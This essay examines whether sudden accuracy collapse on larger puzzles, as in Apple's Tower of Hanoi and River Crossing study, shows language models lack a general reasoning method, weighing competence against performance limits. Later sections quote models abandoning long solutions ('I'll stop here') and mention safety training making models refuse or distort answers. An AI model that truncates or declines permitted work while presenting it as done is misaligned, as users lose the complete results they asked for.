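# When sudden failure on larger problems shows that a general ability is missing

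## The inference from collapse to a missing ability, and the study that made it prominent

To test whether a system has a general method for some kind of problem or has only learned answers to the versions it has met before, researchers often give it larger versions. In long multiplication, for example, someone who knows the method for two-digit numbers can use the same steps on ten-digit numbers, while someone who has memorised a list of products can't go beyond the list. Researchers now commonly use this test on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Sometimes a model handles the small versions almost perfectly but gets nearly everything wrong past a certain size. Many observers then conclude that it never had a general method.

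A larger version of a problem whose rules stay the same is a *scaled instance*, and a fall in accuracy to near zero beyond some size is a *collapse*. With those two terms the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The system solves small instances of a problem.
2. The rules of the problem do not change with size.
3. A general mechanism would therefore carry over to the scaled instances.
4. On the scaled instances, accuracy collapses.
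5. So the system has no general mechanism.

The conclusion follows if the third step is true, but that step is disputed. A *general mechanism* is one procedure that would solve every size of the problem, given enough time and memory and accurate execution. A system could have such a procedure and still fail on a large instance because it ran out of room or made one mistake in a very long series of steps. Its performance would then fall short of its competence. The rival hypothesis is that the system has only a *patchwork*, a set of remembered solutions and special-case rules that covers some sizes or forms of the problem but not others. Under either hypothesis, we would expect success on small instances and failure on sufficiently large ones, so we can't tell from a collapse alone which hypothesis is correct.

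Some researchers make a more specific prediction in the third step. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, hypothesise that genuine algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually as problems grow, whereas pattern matching would break down abruptly. This is more reasonable than demanding perfection at every size, but a formula in the same paper makes it doubtful. Under that formula, a solver with a fixed chance of getting each step right would collapse sharply on a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with each increase in size. The formula does not depend on whether the solver is following the correct procedure. If the formula is even roughly right, abruptness alone is weak evidence of pattern matching.

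### Four puzzles that grow without changing their rules

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study released in June 2025 and revised in November, made the inference prominent. The study tested language models on four puzzles, each of which can be enlarged one step at a time.

The best known of them is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, which starts on the first peg with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. Each move shifts the top disk from one peg to another, and no disk may rest on a smaller one.

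With three disks this takes seven moves. The small disk goes to the third peg, the middle disk goes to the second, and the small disk goes on top of the middle one. That leaves the third peg empty, so the large disk can move there. Then the small disk goes back to the first peg, the middle disk goes onto the large one, and the small disk goes on top.

So the solver spends three moves getting two disks out of the way, one move on the large disk, and three more moves putting the two disks back. The pattern holds for any number of disks. The largest disk cannot move until all the others have left its peg, and they cannot be on its destination either, so they must form a complete stack on the spare peg. If $M(N)$ is the smallest number of moves for $N$ disks, then

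$$M(N) = M(N-1) + 1 + M(N-1) = 2M(N-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1.$$

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, or $M(N) = 2^N - 1$ in general. If $N-1$ disks take $2^{N-1} - 1$ moves, doubling that and adding one gives $2^N - 1$. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. In the legend attached to the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which would take them about 585 billion years according to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a later paper that uses the same puzzle.

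The argument for the formula also gives a recipe for solving the puzzle: move the smaller stack aside, move the largest disk, move the smaller stack back, and treat each smaller stack in the same way. The recipe is the same length for thirty disks as for three. The puzzle suits the inference well because there is no doubt about what a general mechanism would look like. But it is also awkward, because this short recipe produces an enormous written-out answer when there are many disks.

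The other three puzzles grow more slowly:

- In Checker Jumping, $N$ red checkers and $N$ blue ones face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and the two sides must swap places by sliding forward into the space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents must cross in a boat that holds two or three people, and no actor may be in the company of another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
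- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

### How the Apple researchers ran the test

The researchers chose puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. They compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. People scored higher on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was, if anything, easier, but the models did worse on it. Shojaee and colleagues raise the possibility that the models' training text included material from the 2024 exam, in which case part of their success on it may have been memory. With a fixed exam, an outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a model used a method or remembered the answer.

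Most of their experiments concern *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out a long working before they answer. To compare results with and without that working, the researchers ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and matched DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart. They studied the collapse itself in five reasoning systems: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings.

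Each model could write up to 64,000 *tokens* (a token is a word or part of a word). The *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, was 1.0. At this setting, a model picks a token about one time in ten if it has given that token a 10% probability. Two attempts at the same puzzle can therefore differ. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and reported the average.

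A simulator then replayed every answer. For the Tower of Hanoi, it checked at each move that the pegs existed, that the named disk was on top of the source peg, and that the disk would not land on a smaller one. At the end it compared the final position with the goal. An answer did not have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move made the whole answer a failure. This way of grading is clean and gives no credit for plausible prose, but it is severe. A model that makes 254 correct moves out of 255 gets the same score as one that writes nonsense from the start.

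Sample size also matters a little, because a score of zero at one problem size is compatible with occasional success. A system whose true success rate is 10% would fail all 25 attempts about 7% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would do so more than a quarter of the time. Zeros at every size past the threshold are harder to attribute to chance.

### Where accuracy collapsed

The researchers compared the matched pairs and found three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the long working helped and the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at a larger puzzle size.

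The sizes at which the reasoning models collapsed differ a great deal from puzzle to puzzle:

| Puzzle | Fewest moves at size N | Approximate point of collapse | Moves needed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)^2 − 1 | 4 checkers a side | 24 |
| River Crossing | grows roughly in line with N | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | grows roughly in line with N | about 30 blocks | at least 30 |

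These points are approximate and vary by model. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, still solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts but none with nine disks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. More broadly, the reasoning models solved over half of the Tower of Hanoi instances that need around a hundred moves, but consistently failed on other puzzles with much shorter solutions. This is a *jagged failure profile*, in which success and failure do not follow the difficulty that people would expect.

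Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models may have seen or memorised few of them. If so, this supports the patchwork hypothesis. It also weakens one of the study's claimed strengths, because the researchers chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination from training text, and the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise. Solution length is also a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Anyone who knows the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search for the next move, whereas most solvers of River Crossing have to try combinations and back out of dead ends. A system could have a general mechanism for the first puzzle and none for the second, and its results would be just as uneven. The researchers say they use size mostly to follow a model's behaviour within one puzzle, which seems right.

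### What the researchers concluded, and how others took it

In the paper's conclusion, Shojaee and colleagues write that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". Strictly, this means that the models' capability was never general, because a general one would not stop at a threshold. That claim is the fifth step of the inference. The sentence could also mean only that the models stop succeeding. Besides the accuracy curves, the researchers rely on their findings that the models wrote less working near the point of collapse and that supplying the algorithm did not help.

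Elsewhere the wording is milder. The phrase "complete accuracy collapse" in the abstract describes scores, and the abstract ends by saying that the results raise questions about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". According to the limitations section, the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and the researchers mostly had no access to the models' internal states. The revised version drops the largest instances of two puzzles and adds a reply to critics. Its comment on River Crossing is that current models "may have limited capability" for checking constraints while planning, which is a much weaker claim than that the ability is absent.

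Readers were less careful. VentureBeat quoted an entrepreneur, Ruben Hassid, who announced that Apple had just proved that such models "don't actually reason at all". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, though he added that its argument had an interesting weakness. In a later newspaper article, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he wrote that the result all but eviscerated the idea that these systems reason reliably. He also counted it as support for Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who had argued in papers for years that language models cannot plan. The dispute mattered outside academia because some forecasts about advanced AI depend on whether these systems can search for solutions in general, and because the industry had staked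 its hopes for superintelligence on this capacity to reason, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025).

Objections appeared within days. Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of The Illusion of Thinking*, with the language model Claude Opus 4 credited as co-author. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, accepted in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that performance drops sharply, but argued that artefacts of the experiment confound the paper's explanation for the drop. The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper had received far more attention than it deserved, and saw it as another set of trick questions, made so long that the models run out of tokens.

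A later paper, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), disputes the third step. It reports the same kind of collapse on an altered Tower of Hanoi, but attributes it to small random errors that accumulate rather than to a failure of reasoning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* takes no side and leaves what the decline means for "thinking" or "reasoning" to philosophers.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

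The models in the Apple study are now outdated, and so are the particular thresholds measured on them. In an April 2026 paper, Utsho and colleagues tested a later group that included Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking from the earlier study. Their nine tasks include all of Apple's four puzzles except Blocks World, and they report results by difficulty level.

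On the Tower of Hanoi, every model solved the two lowest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 were still succeeding by the fourth. On Checker Jumping, several models failed as early as the second level and nearly all had failed by the fifth or sixth, with GPT-5 Pro lasting the longest. Surprisingly, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro remained stable on River Crossing in the newer test, although the 2025 models had failed at three pairs. The other models still failed from the second level on.

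These results are hard to compare directly with Apple's. Utsho and colleagues record a "fail" when a model gives a complete answer that breaks a rule, and a "collapse" when it gives no complete or readable answer within its budget, so some of their collapses may be due more to answer length than to poor planning. For example, GPT-5 Pro held a perfect record through the sixth level of a demanding logic task, yet was among the models that collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Either a missing procedure or trouble writing out a very long list of moves would explain this.

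## What a general ability does and does not predict

A system may fail a larger problem because it lacks the procedure or because it has trouble writing out a long answer, and the two failures look the same on a score sheet. To separate them, linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity a system has, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), since people who know a language perfectly well still get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses.

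Suppose Ann and Ben each add the same two twenty-digit numbers, writing one under the other and working from right to left. Ann knows to carry a one when a column comes to ten or more, but she misreads a 7 as a 1. Ben never learned to carry. Both get the wrong answer, but only Ben lacks the competence. Ann's misreading is a *slip*, an occasional error in applying a procedure she knows. Her tendency to misread digits is a *performance limit*, meaning anything other than missing competence that stops an ability from showing.

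In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) argued that we need the same distinction between performance and competence when we compare machines with people. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the verb, whereas someone who speaks only English can't follow Mandarin because they don't know the language. Machines differ from people in their hardware, in the form in which they receive a problem and in the answers they can give. A machine could therefore behave quite differently from a person even if the two had similar competence.

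In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This definition of competence makes no claim about a mind. A student can succeed without competence by cheating, or have it and still fail because of panic. A language model can do something like cheating without anyone intending it, because its training text may contain the test questions. Even if it doesn't, the model may be able to piece together an answer from similar questions. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval".

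Psychologists who study people apply the distinction to both successes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf claim that researchers who study language models use it "almost exclusively" to discount successes, and seldom ask whether a bad score hides an ability. They suspect the motive is a reasonable wish not to credit machines with human capacities on thin evidence. An earlier paper, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related complaint that critics had been very sceptical about machines' scores but much less so about the human scores used for comparison. Millière and Rathkopf support their claim with examples but no count, so I would treat it as an informed impression of the field. It fits the headlines about the Apple study well but the technical dispute less well, because critics there proposed performance limits almost at once.

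### Obstacles outside the ability

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of *auxiliary factor*, their term for a cause of failure that is not part of the ability under test.

The most familiar reason a system can fail a task despite having the general ability is that the task makes an extra demand. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average people at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" When Lewis and Mitchell used a scrambled alphabet, the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, and that models count badly without a program to help them. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

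Millière and Rathkopf hold that a demand of the task excuses failure only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. For long addition, having to write the answer in words would qualify, because someone can add correctly and still not know what comes after "quadrillion". Carrying would not qualify because it is part of addition, so we can't say that Ben is a competent adder with a carrying problem.

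A model can also fail because it has too little computation available before it answers, which Millière and Rathkopf call a *test-time computational bottleneck*. A person who can't add two twenty-digit numbers in their head may manage easily with pencil and paper, and written working helps language models in a similar way. One experimental model repeatedly refines its internal state without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". Only the number of rounds changed, so the early wrong answer was poor evidence that the model couldn't get the right one.

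The remaining kind is *mechanistic interference*, in which a system contains a working mechanism but another process disrupts it. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the network had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with its results on new problems. Later in training, the memorised answers disappeared and the results improved. A network can therefore contain both a general mechanism and a patchwork, so failures alone don't show that it has only the patchwork. But this network learned a single narrow task, so its example doesn't show that a large language model that fails at a puzzle has a working method inside it.

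The method also doesn't have to resemble the ones people use. For example, a network that adds in an unfamiliar way is still competent at addition if it correctly solves sums that were not in its training data.

### Did the system try?

A model can fail a task without having attempted it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) accounts for this in its definition. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which, across many questions, the model's output is reliably a success whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the way the software picks each token. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,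 2025) adds the tools available to the model and its token limit.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, in a sense that doesn't imply the model wants anything. Their example is 23 + 34. If the model answers 57 because it is adding, then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model will answer correctly, but it will still answer 57 when the sum changes, so its correct answer isn't evidence of whether it can add. A wrong output that passes the test counts as a failed attempt.

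To evaluate a model, the researcher decides in advance how to test whether it is trying, runs it on many questions under several sets of conditions, and discards the outputs that fail the test. On this account, the model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, and otherwise it lacks the ability.

A model given the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi might write the first 200 of the 1,023 moves correctly, remark that the rest follow the same pattern, and stop. A simulator like Apple's would record a failure. Harding and Sharadin would first ask what the output was directed at, and we can check this for the moves the model wrote. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk goes first to the destination peg if the number of disks is odd and to the spare peg if it is even. A model working on the puzzle should therefore change its opening move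 when we remove one disk, but not when we reword the request. If the model passes this test, it was working on the puzzle for those 200 moves. After that, its output is better explained as describing a solution than as producing one, so the run is weak evidence of whether the model could have finished.

This seems right for a single run, but there are three difficulties:

- **No attempts may be left.** If the model abandons every ten-disk puzzle, there is nothing to check. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions where a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they concede that a model that never tries is a problem for their definition. One repair they consider is to require that the successful action be practically available to the model, as measured by how likely the model is to produce it. A model with almost no chance of writing all 1,023 moves under any prompt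 would then lack the ability, whatever it might do if it tried.
- **Giving up can be a symptom.** Ben might put his pencil down at the first column that needs a carry. Discarding his attempt would throw away the most informative failure we have. It therefore matters whether he stops at the first carry in every sum, or after about twenty columns whatever the digits are.
- **The test can discard slips.** Read literally, it requires the same output after an irrelevant change. But if Ann does the same twenty-digit sum twice, she may slip in different places. The test would then class her wrong answers as non-attempts and leave her with a nearly perfect record. Harding and Sharadin offer it as only one possible test, and for long answers a looser one would work better, for instance that most columns stay the same.

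### A general mechanism, a patchwork and the cases in between

The dispute between a general mechanism and a patchwork is worth having only if evidence could count against either one. People arguing about whether a model "really reasons" also tend to overlook the possibilities in between. The table applies each possibility to addition.

| Hypothesis | What we would expect as the numbers get longer | What would count against it |
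|---|---|---|
| General mechanism with performance limits | Errors increase with the number of columns, and unfamiliar digits matter little | The failures remain after the researcher removes the suspected limits |
| Patchwork | Success follows familiar lengths and digit patterns, and some short sums fail too | Random sums succeed far beyond any length or pattern the system has met |
| General method for one kind of problem only | Addition keeps working, but long multiplication may not | The method carries over to problems with different rules |
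| Correct method, chosen unreliably | Repeated attempts at one sum are a mixture of sound working and guesswork | Telling the system which method to use makes no difference |
| Method that is general up to a fixed memory size | Nearly every sum succeeds up to some length, and every longer one fails | Accuracy falls well before that length, or the limit depends on the digits |

A patchwork can't be a complete list of answers. If we allow leading zeros, there are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to memorise. A system that gets random ten-digit sums right must therefore be using rules of some kind, though those rules can still be patches.

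Suppose an adder carries a one only when the two digits in a column add up to ten or more, without counting any one carried into that column. Given 357 + 248, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries a one. In the tens column, 5 + 4 plus the carried one makes 10, so it writes 0. It should carry again, but it doesn't because 5 + 4 is only 9. It answers 505 instead of 605.

With random digits, this adder gets about 95% of two-digit sums right, about 65% of ten-digit sums and about 9% of fifty-digit sums. Its accuracy falls gradually, even though its rule is defective at every length. A mechanical adding machine with ten number wheels carries correctly in every column and gets every sum right until the total needs an eleventh digit, when it fails. So a defective procedure can fail gradually and a sound one abruptly, which is the reverse of what Utsho and colleagues hypothesised about pattern matching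 and genuine algorithms.

Adding a wheel to the ten-wheel machine would show whether its mechanism is general. If the new wheel works like the others, the procedure was general and only the storage was limited. If every extra column needs newly designed parts, the machine is closer to a patchwork. For a language model, the equivalent of adding a wheel would be giving it more room for its working, though the model also has to be able to use that room.

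A system that has a general method but doesn't reliably choose it is harder to identify, because its average score can match that of a system with a weak grasp of the method. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Zhong and colleagues showing that several algorithms for the same task can run side by side in one trained network and may interfere with one another. A general procedure and an approximate one could together produce a mediocre score, even though the general one would be nearly perfect alone. Averages over many attempts hide this, so we need to look at individual attempts.

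### Finding a method, carrying it out and checking the result

"General reasoning" covers at least three abilities, and a child can have any one of them without the others. The first is finding a method, as a child who has never seen carrying might do by working out that ten ones make a ten. The second is applying a method. A child who learned carrying at school can use it on long numbers even if she could never have invented it. The third is noticing that an answer can't be right, which a child might be good at while being bad at the other two.

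Finding a method, carrying it out and checking the result each need a separate test. We can test whether a system can find a method for addition by asking it for a rule or program that adds numbers of any length, which keeps the answer short. We can test whether it can carry out the method by giving it the rule and counting how many columns it gets right. To test checking, we can show it finished sums, some of them altered, and ask which are wrong.

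A system that checks an answer by repeating the defective procedure that produced it will not catch the mistake. The adder with the carrying fault, for example, will get 505 again when it adds 357 and 248. Another way to check is casting out nines, in which you add up the digits of each number until one digit is left. This reduces 357 to 6 and 248 to 5, which add up to 11, which reduces to 2. The correct answer, 605, also reduces to 2, but 505 reduces to 1, so it must be wrong. This method misses any error that is a multiple of nine, but a system can use it to reject a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one.

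A wrong answer to a very long sum is weak evidence about whether the system could have found the method or would recognise the answer as wrong. In the Apple study, the models did no better when the researchers supplied the algorithm. If that result holds up, it is evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the method, but not that they couldn't have found it, since they didn't need to. Conversely, a model that writes a perfect program for the Tower of Hanoi can find or recall a method, but may still be unable to follow it for a thousand moves.

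### Can "it was only a performance limit" excuse anything?

If limited memory, awkward wording and interference can each hide an ability, a model's defenders can always attribute a failure to a performance limit. By the same argument, a printed table of two-digit sums has a general ability to add, limited only by the size of the page. A claim of competence isn't worth much if no result could count against it.

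I think there is a good reply, but whoever offers the excuse has to name the limit in advance, measure it independently of the failure, and say what will happen when it is removed. Suppose someone says that a model can add but loses its place in long rows of digits. We can test that separately by asking it to copy twenty-digit numbers or to report the twelfth digit. If losing its place was the problem, labeling the columns should raise its accuracy by roughly as much as we would expect from its copying errors. Labels should make very little difference for Ben.

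*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing a model's grammar. Researchers often ask a model which of two sentences is better English, which requires it to report a judgement as well as be sensitive to the grammar. They can also measure the probabilities the model assigns to the words themselves, for example to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Across six models, now old, measuring probabilities generally gave better or similar results, and the model's answers agreed less with those probabilities as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a bad result from such questions can't be conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical generalisation.

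Blaming a failure on something other than a missing ability can also be wrong. Firestone gives one case from psychology where such an explanation seems right and one where it seems wrong. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, which could mean that they don't understand it or that they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists used a test that needed no hand control, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, and the proposed explanation was the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers got around this limit by teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which makes it much more plausible that he lacked the competence for language.

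Firestone's example from machines is a set of image-recognition networks that couldn't learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considered the likely performance limits, found that none of them explained the failure, and concluded that the difference between people and the networks was real. That seems fair for those networks. The researchers who ran the experiment went further, suggesting a fundamental inability in "feedforward" networks, which pass information in one direction only. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for certain visual reasoning tasks. A conclusion that is well supported for one system can therefore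 be wrong for the whole class of systems it belongs to.

The three requirements don't settle every case. Outsiders can't always measure or remove a limit, especially in a commercial model. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in its model GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Removing a limit can also mean supplying the ability. If we give Ben a calculator, his answers improve, but he still can't carry. And a determined defender can propose a new limit each time an old one fails. This is logically possible, but each failed prediction makes the defence less plausible, by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio.

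People also disagree about which ability is in question. Sustaining accuracy over a thousand columns is an auxiliary factor if we want to know whether a model knows how to add, but it is part of the ability if we want to know whether the model can be trusted with thousand-column sums. In the second case, it is a mistake to call a failure "only" a performance limit. I suspect that some of the argument about the Apple study comes from this disagreement, with one side talking about knowledge of a procedure and the other about sustained, reliable execution.

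Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, warn social scientists against two mistakes in interpreting a language model's failure. The task may be beyond every language model, or only the one tested. The model may be capable of it but refuse or distort the answer because of its safety training, or the researcher may have written a poor prompt. *Overinterpretation* means taking a low-level problem, such as a bad prompt, as evidence of a fundamental incapacity. *Underinterpretation* means treating such an incapacity as a prompting problem and wasting effort on an improvement that may never come. They argue that anyone who claims a general incapacity has to rule out the other explanations convincingly.

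They also say that a single success is enough to demonstrate a potential capacity, while a single failure can't justify sweeping claims that it is lacking. They are surely right about failure. A failed item is "an observation rather than a diagnosis", as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) puts it, because it may come from unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer. Whether a single success is enough depends on the problem. A model that picks a random whole number from 50 to 60 will get 23 + 34 right about one time in eleven, but it's hard to see how luck could produce the correct answer to a new twenty-digit sum.

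## Checking that the failed problems were a fair test

A wrong answer is evidence against an ability only if a system with that ability could have given the right one. For the Apple study, this means checking that each puzzle has a solution, that the written solution fits within the model's output limit, that the instructions match the grading, and that the model attempted the puzzle. The first version of the study included puzzles with no solution, and critics have argued that some of the other failed puzzles were unfair tests too.

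### Puzzles with no solution

The River Crossing boat held two people when there were two or three pairs of actors and agents, and three people when there were more. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three. The first version of the Apple study included these unsolvable puzzles, and its simulator marked every answer to them as a failure.

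The rules explain why six pairs are stuck. An actor can't be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. So once there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, and each bank holds only complete pairs. Suppose all six pairs start on the left. The first boat to leave agents on the right can carry at most three of them, so at least three stay on the left. Someone then has to bring the boat back. Under the rules, the only people who can return are one complete pair or all the agents on the right, which undoes the progress.

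If one pair comes back, there are at least four agents on the left. They can't all cross together in a boat for three. If only some of them cross, the banks must again hold complete pairs, so just one pair can cross, and then another pair has to bring the boat back. This can repeat forever. With five pairs, only three agents are on the left at the same stage, so they can all cross together and the puzzle has a solution.

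Every solver scores zero on the six-pair puzzle, whether it has a general mechanism, a patchwork or neither. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here it is exactly 1, so the result isn't evidence for either hypothesis.

Lawsen also claims that the models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable. This may have happened, but the comment includes no transcript showing it. Apple's prompt includes the question "How should they cross the river?", which suggests that a crossing is possible. An impossible puzzle could be a good test if the prompt specified what to answer when there is no solution and the grader accepted that answer. Even then, a solver that only imitates familiar solutions would probably list moves.

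The researchers could have caught the problem with a simple computer search. Twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible arrangements, and a program can search all of them almost instantly.

In the revised study, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that six pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They also reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. This seems a fair defence of the main result, because the impossible puzzles were all past the point of collapse, so removing them doesn't change where the collapse happens.

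### Answers too long to write out

The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, but with enough disks the solution is too long for a model to write. Using OpenAI's software for counting tokens, Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. The final list for $N$ disks then needs roughly

$$T(N) \approx 10\,(2^N - 1) + C$$

tokens, where $C$ is a small allowance for the text around the list. Leaving $C$ out, the answers compare with Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens as follows:

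| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the final list | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

Lawsen puts the ceiling at 12 to 13 disks. Twelve is the largest whole number that fits, and even that is generous, because the working counts toward the same token limit as the answer. Apple instructed the models in its prompt to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. A model that wrote the twelve-disk list once in its working and once in its answer would need about 82,000 tokens, so its ceiling would be 11.

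The first version of the Apple study included attempts at 15-disk problems, whose solutions were too long for any model to write out in full. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the solution takes up only a few percent of the output limit.

After correcting a calculation in an earlier draft of the comment, Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes "well before" the token limit. The draft had assumed that the models write out the whole list of moves again at every step of their working. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and seven disks would need about 81,000, just over the limit. This would have explained the collapse better, because the models failed at almost exactly that size. But other commenters pointed out that on large puzzles the models go straight to the final list.

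Shojaee and colleagues make the same point in their reply, and add that the first wrong move usually comes early, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that breaks a rule at move 40 hasn't reached its output limit. They also dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks. The arithmetic and the early errors rule out the output limit as the cause of the original collapse.

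Lawsen's fallback argument is that the models may stop because they misjudge how much room they have for output, in which case the limit matters even if they never reach it. This claim concerns whether the models attempted the puzzles, and it needs different evidence.

### Instructions that ask for more than the grader

Lawsen quotes Apple's Blocks World prompt as requiring "the minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding any valid solution is much easier than finding the shortest one. If there is room to lay every block out separately, a solver can take all the stacks apart and then build the new ones, which never takes more than two moves per block. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large puzzle. A model that followed the instruction could have spent its effort looking for a shorter solution when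 it already had a valid one.

It isn't clear which wording the models received. In the Tower of Hanoi prompt printed in the revised Apple paper, the models are asked only for "the sequence of moves". But in the paper's excerpt of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working on the two-disk puzzle, the model refers to an instruction to "find the minimum sequence of moves". Perhaps the model misstated the instruction, or the printed prompt differs from the one used in that run. The difference hardly matters for the Tower of Hanoi, since the usual procedure produces the shortest solution.

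In Blocks World, the simulator never marked a valid answer wrong for being too long, so the instruction to find a minimum solution could have hurt the models only by leading them into a harder search. Testing this would require running the same puzzles with and without the word "minimum" and comparing the scores. Lawsen reports no such experiment, so the objection is a reason to be cautious about the Blocks World results but does not yet explain them.

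### Attempts that stop early

One result in the Apple study suggests that the models may have stopped attempting to solve the harder puzzles. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer working, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, even though the puzzles were harder and they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues first described this pattern as consistent across all three models, but in the revised version they call it common across most of their experiments. They interpret it as a fundamental limit on how these models scale up their reasoning.

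Shorter working could also mean that the models avoided writing out such a long answer. Lawsen cites a Twitter user who reran the Tower of Hanoi and captured a model writing, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When the blogger Goedecke tried the puzzle on DeepSeek-R1, the model wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. Goedecke argues that past eight or nine disks, the puzzle stops testing whether a model can work through the moves and starts testing whether it can invent a shortcut.

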